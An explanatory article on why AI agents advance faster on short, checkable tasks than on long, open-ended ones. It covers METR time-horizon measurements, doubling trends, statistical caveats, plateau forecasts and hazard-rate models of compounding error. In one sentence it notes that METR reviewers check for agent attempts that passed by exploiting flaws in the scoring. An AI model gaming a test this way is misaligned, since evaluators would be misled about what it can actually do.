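# Why AI improves faster on small, well-defined tasks than on large, open-ended ones, and what this means for automation

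## What makes a task small and bounded, or large and open-ended

AI systems built on language models now complete many tasks that would take a skilled person several days, as long as someone has stated the goal and the result can be tested. They do worse on projects where the worker has to work out the goal along the way and only an informed person can judge the result. Researchers disagree about how large this difference is, what causes it and whether it is shrinking. The answers bear on which jobs, and which parts of jobs, employers could automate over the next few years.

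One example of a small, bounded task is fixing an online shop that charges the wrong total whenever a customer uses a discount code. An engineer has already written a test, a few lines of code that put a discounted item in a basket and compare the total with the right figure, and it currently fails. The task is to change the shop's code until that test passes and all the older tests still pass. Whoever takes it on is given the goal, the code and a way to tell when the work is done.

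Now suppose the head of a five-person research team has to choose one of a dozen questions for the team to study over the next six months, and the team then has to do the research. The best choice depends on what rival groups are about to publish, what the equipment can handle and what the five people are good at, and no single document contains all of that information. Two months in, an odd result may suggest that it was a bad question. Someone has to decide whether to rephrase it or drop it, and later whether the findings are solid enough to publish.

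The bug fix is a bounded task because it has a stated goal, the worker has the needed inputs, and there is a clear test of success. The research programme is an open-ended task, in which the worker must partly decide what to aim for, what matters and when the work is good enough. A task is checkable (or verifiable) if a program or a quick procedure can mark its result right or wrong. Bounded tasks are usually checkable, but not always. Pouring a concrete floor to a stated strength is bounded but not checkable in this sense, because the standard strength test comes 28 days later. A judgement task is one where no automatic test captures what makes a result good, and experts have to assess it.

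OpenAI drew much the same line through the work of its own staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI also sorted its AI systems' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on through to communicating the findings, and high-level planning made up a minimal share. (That share is weak evidence about ability. A plan for six months of work can fit on a page, while the code for it fills thousands.)

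### Models and agents

A language model is a program, trained on an enormous amount of text, that continues the text it is given. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including instructions, documents and its own earlier output. Text outside the window has no effect on what the model produces next unless something brings it back in.

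On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps without a person intervening. To fix the discount bug, the model first produces a command to open the failing test. An ordinary program executes the command and adds the file's contents to the text. The model then produces a command to search the shop's code, then one to edit a line, then one to run the test again. If the test still fails, the program adds the error message to the text and the loop repeats, perhaps hundreds of times.

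An agent fixing a bug gets information after each attempt about whether the fix works. An agent planning a research programme can also work in rounds, reading papers and starting experiments, but it cannot run a command to find out whether the team has picked the wrong question.

### Length and clarity

People who call a task "large" may mean that it is long or that it is vague, and it helps to separate the two. Length is the working time a capable person would need. Clarity is how much the worker is told at the start about the goal and the test for success.

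A task's length depends on who does it. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, timed people who knew the field but had no background in the particular task. Someone who has maintained the shop's code for five years might fix the discount bug in ten minutes, while a competent newcomer might need two hours. METR would use the newcomer's time. From such timings, it estimates an agent's time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%.

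An agent may finish a task in far less time than a person would need. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, described results from MirrorCode, a set of long programming tasks released by METR and the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 finished one of them in 14 hours at a computing cost of $251. METR and Epoch AI believe the same task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. The upper estimate is more than eight times the lower, so human time is only a rough measure of length for tasks this large. At the time, the models still could not complete the hardest MirrorCode tasks.

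MirrorCode is an example of work that is long but checkable. The programmer Simon Willison describes another, JustHTML, a program that turns the raw code of web pages into an orderly structure. Emil Stenström built it with coding agents, which worked against a comprehensive library of existing tests. Willison then used an agent to translate the whole program into another programming language in four and a half hours. The agents had a lot of help, because other people had already worked out, case by case, what such a program should do and had written the answers down as tests. So how clear a task is depends on how someone hands it over, and people can make it clearer by doing the unclear part beforehand.

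Short but unclear work is just as common. An editor may have ten minutes to decide whether a headline is fair to the person it names. METR's November 2026 update to its measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a comparable new task. Models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Grading a single argument need not take long, but graders have no agreed procedure for telling a good argument from a bad one.

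| | Goal and success test supplied | Worker must settle the goal or the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Fixing a bug that has a failing test | Grading a philosophical argument |
| Long | Several weeks of programming against automatic tests | Choosing a research programme and carrying it out |

These two dimensions don't account for everything that makes a task hard. Making coffee is short and well defined, yet METR (2026) put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for doing it in the real world at about two minutes. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Length in hours is therefore a poor guide to difficulty unless one knows the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* similarly argues that when the best systems managed hour-long software tasks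 half the time, it was unsurprising that many much shorter tasks in real jobs still needed people.

In ordinary work, longer tasks tend to be less clearly defined, so the two properties are easy to confuse. Steve Newman, an engineer who helped create the program that became Google Docs, compared two of his past projects in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*. The early version of Google Docs took three people about four months. They could keep the whole system in their heads and fixed problems as they arose. Newman's later company, Scalyr, spent ten years and roughly 100 person-years on a system for analysing computer logs. Midway through, its largest customer left, and after months of discussion the team changed its goal. It concluded that its real advantage was processing large volumes of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea, and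 spent several more years building on that.

Newman argues more broadly that nobody can cut such a project into bounded tasks without losing something. An engineer who finishes one piece also learns a little more about the problem, and twenty such small lessons may add up to a reason to rethink the whole approach. If a separate agent does each piece and keeps no memory of it afterwards, those lessons are lost.

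This seems right about projects like Scalyr, though it rests on one engineer's recollection of two projects that differed in length, clarity and team size. It also may not apply to every field. A reader who works on language-model research replied that projects there last three or four months on average, that even major ones rarely exceed nine, and that such work may be easier to automate than software engineering as a whole.

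The same problem affects comparisons between tests and jobs. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, contrasts adjusting a small language model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear criterion of success. The second job is longer and less clearly defined, and it involves more work at once. If a model manages the first and fails at the second, researchers can't tell which difference caused the failure. To separate the effects of these differences, they need less common kinds of tasks, such as long tasks with clear goals and short ones with unclear goals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in METR's main test suite as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can apply, so the suite covers only clear tasks.

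### Three claims about the gap

Discussions of the gap often treat three claims as one: that models score lower on large, open-ended tasks, that they improve more slowly on those tasks, and that gains on benchmarks (the standard sets of test tasks) show up only later in actual work. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The claim about scores is the easiest to test, because it takes only one round of measurement on current models. The test needs both kinds of task, human results for comparison and, ideally, tasks of equal length. The scoring of philosophical arguments at least has the human comparison. Newsroom America reported that METR also had models design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. That result is striking, but how much this reflects the models' ability depends on how many human designs the same staff would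 have accepted, since strict judges might have rejected those too.

Slower improvement is harder to establish, because it requires measurements at several dates. If a model's time horizon is 16 hours on checkable tasks and one hour on judgement tasks, and both double every six months, judgement tasks will stay two years behind even though they improve at the same rate. Percentage scores make the comparison harder still, because a rise from 20% to 30% on one test can't be directly compared with a rise from 80% to 90% on another.

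Some early evidence points against this claim. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* examined subsets of tasks sorted by "messiness" and found that its results did not depend much on which tasks it included. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, the horizon grew faster than on METR's own suite. But the human times for that collection were estimates, and programs marked the answers, so even the messy tasks could be checked automatically. This evidence gives reason to doubt that messiness alone slows progress, but it leaves open whether progress is slower on judgement tasks.

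Evidence that gains arrive late has to come from workplaces. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, while the economic effects of AI remained muted. That is suggestive, but a company can be slow to use a capable system for reasons unrelated to unclear goals, such as needing to grant access to its records or decide who is responsible for mistakes. Gains could therefore arrive late even in work that a program can check from start to finish.

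Delegated tasks, which are pieces of real work that a person hands to an agent on the job, show more directly how agents perform at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that agents can complete at a given success rate. At a success rate of 80%, he calculated that horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own staff's work. This ratio is for a single date, so working out how many months or years real work lags behind benchmarks would require a record of both over time. Agents have also improved on work inside OpenAI. They finished 46% of delegated research tasks of two to four human hours without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary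 by Task* (2026).

### Five possible causes

None of this explains why models fail more often as tasks get longer. Five explanations are on the table:

1. Long tasks tend to be less well defined and to call for taste, which models seem to lack.
2. Long tasks more often need narrow expertise, the sort of specialist know-how that is hard to look up, and models may not have it.
3. Long tasks take more steps, so a small chance of failure at each step has more opportunities to spoil the result.
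4. Long tasks carry a model away from the conditions of its training, because it has to continue from a mass of its own earlier output, and mistakes in that output can make further mistakes more likely.
5. Long tasks require decisions about how to spend time and computing power and when to abandon a failing approach, and models manage these poorly.

All five concern what goes wrong while an agent is working. Long tasks might also give agents trouble because training probably contains far more short tasks than long ones. Short tasks are easier to write, and a developer can run a model through many ten-minute exercises with the computing power needed for one that lasts a week.

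## How success falls with task length, and how fast that is changing

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure how steeply AI agents' success falls as tasks get longer and how quickly agents are improving. They come almost entirely from tasks with checkable results, so they are better evidence about long tasks than about unclear ones.

### From human times to a time horizon

For its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 tasks and began by timing people on them. One of the shortest, picking out the script from a list of four files, takes three seconds. A much longer one, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes about eight hours. Professionals with an average of five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts. When several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of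 their times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. When nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

Agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 paper. A program scores every attempt, and METR converts partial scores to pass or fail by comparing them with human performance. Reviewers also look for attempts that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

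METR plots each agent's success rate against how long tasks take humans, and fits a curve that falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%.

At the task length where a model succeeds 50% of the time, it tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task ended the same way, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent. So retrying a failed task helps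 less than the 50% figure might suggest.

METR also counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at once. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task, because each fix may reveal problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

### Why steady progress can look like a widening gap

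METR's curve has this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, or how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, only the ratio of t to h matters. If two agents have equal slopes, one with a one-minute horizon has the same chance on a two-minute task as one with a ten-hour horizon has on a twenty-hour task.

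The formula is easier to use when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are (h/t)^b. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so the 80% horizon is h(1/4)^(1/b).

With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon. METR measured a similar ratio for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. The models in the 2025 paper had 50% horizons four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which implies slopes between about 0.8 and 1.

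Now suppose that better models quadruple the horizon, once at an early stage and once much later, with the slope fixed at 0.6.

| 50% horizon | Success on a 15-minute task | Success on a 40-hour task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 44% | 4% | 40 points |
| 40 minutes | 64% | 8% | 56 points |
| 12 hours | 91% | 33% | 58 points |
| 48 hours | 96% | 53% | 43 points |

When the horizon grows from 10 to 40 minutes, success rises 20 points on the short task and 4 on the long one, so AI appears to be improving almost only at small jobs. When the horizon grows from 12 to 48 hours, success rises 5 points on the short task and 20 on the long one, so the gap appears to be closing.

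The rate of progress is the same in both cases, since each quadrupling multiplies the odds of success by about 2.3 on both tasks. The success rate changes most when a task's length is near the horizon, and very little when the agent almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

A widening gap in percentage points is therefore poor evidence that models improve more slowly on long tasks. A slope that steepened from one generation of models to the next would be better evidence, because it would mean the odds of success were rising less on long tasks than on short ones.

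One possible explanation for the fall in success on longer tasks is a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute of work.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In the 2025 paper, METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons over those six years and found that they doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. METR calculates such intervals by repeating the analysis thousands of times on randomly redrawn tasks and attempts, then reporting the range that contains 95% of the results. The 80% horizon doubled about as quickly, every 204 days.

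There were already signs that the pace was picking up. o3's horizon was above the long-run trend, and Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The first five rows below come from that release. The last row combines METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 with the interval that METR's Ajeya Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

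| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

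The January figures for the newest models are slightly too high because of a statistical mistake that inflated estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. METR corrected the mistake in March.

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, the same as METR had found with the old tasks and a longer list of models. It looked much shorter for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 (165 with the old tasks) and 89 days for those released since 2024 (109 with the old tasks). Doubling every 196 days means growing about 3.6-fold a year, and doubling every 89 days means growing about 17-fold.

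Part of this extra speed came from the change of tasks. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the old tasks had also shown faster growth since 2024, so the change of suite can't account for all of the extra speed.

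*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, linked the faster pace to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. The post predicted that growth in horizons would start to slow in 2026, once this training took up a large share of the computing budget and companies could no longer expand it so cheaply.

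By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Its suite had 19 software tasks that it expected to take people more than eight hours, and Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added tasks with much longer estimated human times. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This is between the two recent figures from Time Horizon 1.1, so the longer tasks did not reveal a much slower trend than the old suite had shown. The predicted slowdown was not obvious either, though a line fitted to several years of models would take a while to reflect one.

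Doubling times also determine how long it takes for occasional success to become reliable success. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) estimated from the 2025 figures that agents' success rate on a task would rise from 50% to 80% in two doublings, or about 14 months. With the shallower slope of 0.6, the same improvement takes 3.3 doublings, or about a year at 3.6 months per doubling.

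Horizons at higher reliability are harder to estimate. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. If the formula with a slope of 0.6 held at that level, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds.

### How far to trust the hours

The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is wide mainly because Time Horizon 1.1 had few tasks near the top of its range and none longer than 30 hours. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

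Because there are so few long tasks, a handful can change the result a great deal. In a March 2026 note on its statistical choices, METR recalculated the horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but that of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of the drop came from a few machine-learning engineering tasks, each rated at eight hours, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores looked legitimate.

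The human times are also rough. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true time, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The largest values in noisy measurements tend to be too high, so some of the longest tasks probably take less time than their labels indicate. When METR tried to correct for this, the best models' horizons fell by about 30%, with a plausible range from no change to a 60% cut.

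Another flaw has the opposite effect. METR averages the times of only the successful attempts, and in the 2025 paper people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute or so. If half the people who try a task never finish it, the average time of those who finish makes the task look too easy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong writer published in late November 2026, found that accounting for these failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

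METR's time horizons also depend heavily on its use of newcomers' times. In a small experiment for the 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as its maintainers did. The agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio held for longer tasks (nobody has shown that it does), a 12-hour horizon would correspond to roughly 40 minutes to two and a half hours of work by an engineer who already knew the code. The shorter times are the relevant ones for an employer comparing an agent with experienced staff.

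Errors like these distort the doubling time much less than they distort the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

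Only errors that differ between short and long tasks distort the estimated doubling time. Such an error seems to have affected SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which METR found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, against 143 days on its own tasks for models from 2024. The time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench problems were too low, which made the weaker models' horizons too short and exaggerated the growth. ErnestScribbler could not check for a similar error in METR's suite, where stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the longest tasks are harder than their times suggest, and horizons have grown even faster than METR reports.

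### What the shape of the curve hides

METR's March note reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed all of them, its headline number, the 50% horizon, fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

This happens because the formula assigns an extremely low probability to failure on a very easy task. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

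Commenters on the LessWrong post about tenfold growth noticed that 50% and 80% horizons no longer seemed to be rising together. Some of that divergence may arise because the formula fits easy tasks poorly, which lengthens one horizon and shortens the other.

METR also tested how well different curves predicted held-out results, and a curve with one slope shared by all models did best. This doesn't prove that the slopes are equal, because a separate slope for each model is hard to estimate from so few tasks. But with a shared slope, the odds of success rise by the same proportion on long and short tasks as models improve. The drift from slopes of 0.8 or more to about 0.6, if it is real, would mean that models have been improving faster on long tasks. So these data give no reason to think that length itself slows progress on checkable work of up to about 30 hours.

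Nguyen and Fithian used each model's passes and failures to estimate how hard every task was for AI, then compared those estimates with how long the tasks took people. Tasks that took people longer were generally harder for the models, but difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore already close to being able to do 30-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

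This affects how to interpret the horizons in minutes more than how to interpret the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated a general ability score for each model, not expressed in human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to track the models' overall ability on these tasks well, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. There could be more flat stretches, or steep ones, among tasks longer than 30 hours, and nobody can tell from the shorter tasks where they would be.

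### The case for a plateau

The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that an S-curve fitted METR's data at least as well as an exponential did. Their data ended with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. Their fitted curve had its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025.

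The S-curve fitted by Ge and colleagues came much closer to the data than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. They acknowledged that the comparison was unfair to the exponential, because they measured errors in units of time, where the few longest horizons dominate. METR had fitted its line to logarithms, which give a proportional error the same weight at two minutes as at two hours. METR objects to S-curves because small changes in the early data can produce very different ceilings.

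Later models offer a better test. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice the height of its inflection point. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, the leading models released around June 2025 had horizons of under two hours, so if the inflection point was then, the ceiling should be below four hours. Eight months later, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval is above five.

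Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model that is harder to dismiss. It treats the horizon as the product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve. One is base ability, gained mainly from training on text, and the other is the boost from reasoning, where a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. They estimated that base ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would do so in June 2026. The combined forecast stayed close to METR's until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

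So the results for Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos 5 don't count against this version. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR judged it roughly on trend, but both forecasts predicted as much for that date.

Evidence from after July suggests that the plateau Ge and colleagues forecast for mid-2026 has not appeared, at least on verifiable tasks. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on such tasks. It relied mainly on strong results in a single task and on information from Anthropic, so this judgement would be weak evidence by itself. But METR's November update, which used a much larger set of tasks, also found continued exponential growth on some capabilities, according to Newsroom America.

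Their more general argument doesn't depend on those dates. They proved that several S-curves multiplied together can look like unbroken exponential growth, as long as each new curve takes off before the last one flattens. On that view, reasoning took over from the growth of base models as the source of progress, and the exponential trend will continue only if something else takes over from reasoning, which can't be predicted from the trend line.

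### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's main suite consists mostly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. In 2025, METR also compared horizons in other domains and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were up to a hundred times shorter, which would amount to a lag of about two years if horizons double every 3.6 months. Across all economically valuable tasks, METR expects horizons to differ by factors of a thousand or more.

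In some kinds of work, the time a person needs for a task is only weakly related to whether a model succeeds at it. METR found this when it tried its method on questions about videos, and Nguyen and Fithian note that Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak link in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The curve can still produce a horizon for such work, but if half-hour tasks are barely harder for a model than five-minute ones, the horizon does little to help an employer decide which tasks to hand over.

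## How small errors add up over many steps

The simplest explanation for the gap is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. This explanation could hold even if the steps in a long task were no harder than those in a short one, and its predictions are precise enough to check.

### From one step to many

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. To find the number of steps at which it has an even chance, set this equal to one half and solve for n:

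n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.693 / e

The approximation is good when e is small.

| Errors per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which the chance is even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 1% | 37% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 |

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate keeps halving at a steady pace, the horizon grows exponentially. On this model, the tenfold yearly growth in METR's latest update would require the error rate to fall tenfold each year, for example from 1% to 0.1% in one year and to 0.01% in the next.

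Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such progress would seem to stall if measured only on single steps. Accuracy would rise from 99% to 99.9% in the first year, a gain of 0.9 points, and to 99.99% in the second, a gain of 0.09 points, while the horizon grew a hundredfold over the two years. So if compounding errors were the only factor, progress would look slowest on the smallest tasks.

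Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, illustrate the same point with two software engineers. One checks an agent's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes at each check. This engineer will eventually see little difference between good models and better ones, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task that the agent can finish at a tolerable risk of failure, and that task keeps getting longer as long as the error rate keeps falling.

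However, using a standard estimate of how language models improve with scale, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much computing power in training. Companies haven't increased their computing power by nearly that much every few months. Most of the growth in horizons must therefore come from other sources, such as more efficient training methods, practice on agent tasks, or models that catch more of their own mistakes.

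Fixing mistakes has a large effect because e includes only the mistakes left unfixed. An agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten has the same horizon as one that makes mistakes on 0.1% of steps and fixes none, so the horizon alone doesn't show whether an agent makes few mistakes or fixes most of them.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

Steps are hard to count in real work, since one command may change a single file or hundreds of them. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, instead measures an agent's progress by the minutes a human would need to do the same work. Ord hypothesizes that the hazard rate is constant, meaning that each minute of work carries the same risk of failure. If so, the success rate falls with task length as a radioactive substance decays over time, and the agent's 50% horizon is its half-life.

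If this hypothesis is right, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This would explain why an agent with an eight-hour time horizon can't do a sixteen-hour task by treating it as two eight-hour tasks.

The hypothesis also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of nearly four hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes.

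Early evidence was consistent with Ord's model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had time horizons of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which was within the margin of error of Ord's prediction. His curve also fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve did, using one adjustable number per AI model instead of two.

A constant hazard fits later models less well. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted slopes to METR's newer data. These slopes imply that the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.22 for o3, 0.17 for GPT-5, 0.13 for GPT-5.2 and 0.10 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.6, that means an 80% horizon less than a third as long as a constant hazard would predict.

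Some of this shortfall may come from the measurements. On METR's older tasks, Zhao's slopes give ratios of 0.27 for o3 and 0.29 for GPT-5, much closer to the prediction, so the ratio depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. Failures on very easy tasks also lower the ratio, which would be a little over 0.2 for Opus 4.6 without them. Errors in the human times lower it too. METR thinks that correcting them might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though anything from no change to a 50% increase is plausible. A constant hazard could still be roughly right for some models, but it no longer looks like a safe default assumption.

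### Ord's change of view

In February 2026, Ord gave up the hypothesis. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, cites a reanalysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. Its formula is

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the overall scale, and k describes how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's original one. If k is above 1, the hazard rises as time passes, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard falls.

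For every model, k was below 1, usually around 0.6. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles. Newer models had lower hazards overall, but k had hardly changed over the years. For people k was lower, about 0.37, so their success fell more slowly on long tasks. Ord's 2025 paper had already noticed this. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%.

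The choice of curve matters most for work that needs high reliability. The Weibull and logistic curves predict success about equally well over the range where METR has plenty of data. But Ord notes that the 99% horizon, the length of task an agent can complete with a 1% risk of failure, is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic one. So nobody can say with any confidence how long that horizon is for these agents.

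A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces a falling hazard, so the curves don't show that an agent that gets through the early part of a task has understood the problem and rarely fails afterwards. For the same reason, they don't show that people are better than agents at recovering from a bad start.

### What repeated runs can reveal

An agent might face equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, with a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on an easy task and a 10% chance on a hard one. Within each task, the chance of failure per hour stays constant.

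On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 50% of the time on average. On two-hour tasks, it succeeds 81% of the time if they are easy and 1% if they are hard, for an average of 41%. On three-hour tasks, the average is about 37%. The averages alone suggest that half of all attempts fail in the first hour, 18% of the survivors fail in the second and 11% fail in the third. The hazard seems to fall sharply only because almost all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones.

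Ord warned of this effect in a footnote in 2025. In November 2026, Zhao proved that any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises as the agent works. More data of the same sort can't distinguish between the three possibilities, because they predict exactly the same success rates.

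Running each task twice does help. In the example, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 81% for easy tasks and 1% for hard ones, so the average is 41%. This equals the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks, and the two rates match for any mixture of easy and hard tasks as long as the hazard is constant within each task. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, so two successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard fell, the matching task would be longer than two hours.

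METR's data include repeated runs, so Zhao could apply this test. No model's results clearly pointed to a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. In the older data, the results for the five strongest models all pointed to a rising hazard. For these models, two successes on a one-hour task were about as likely as one success on a task of 71 to 81 minutes.

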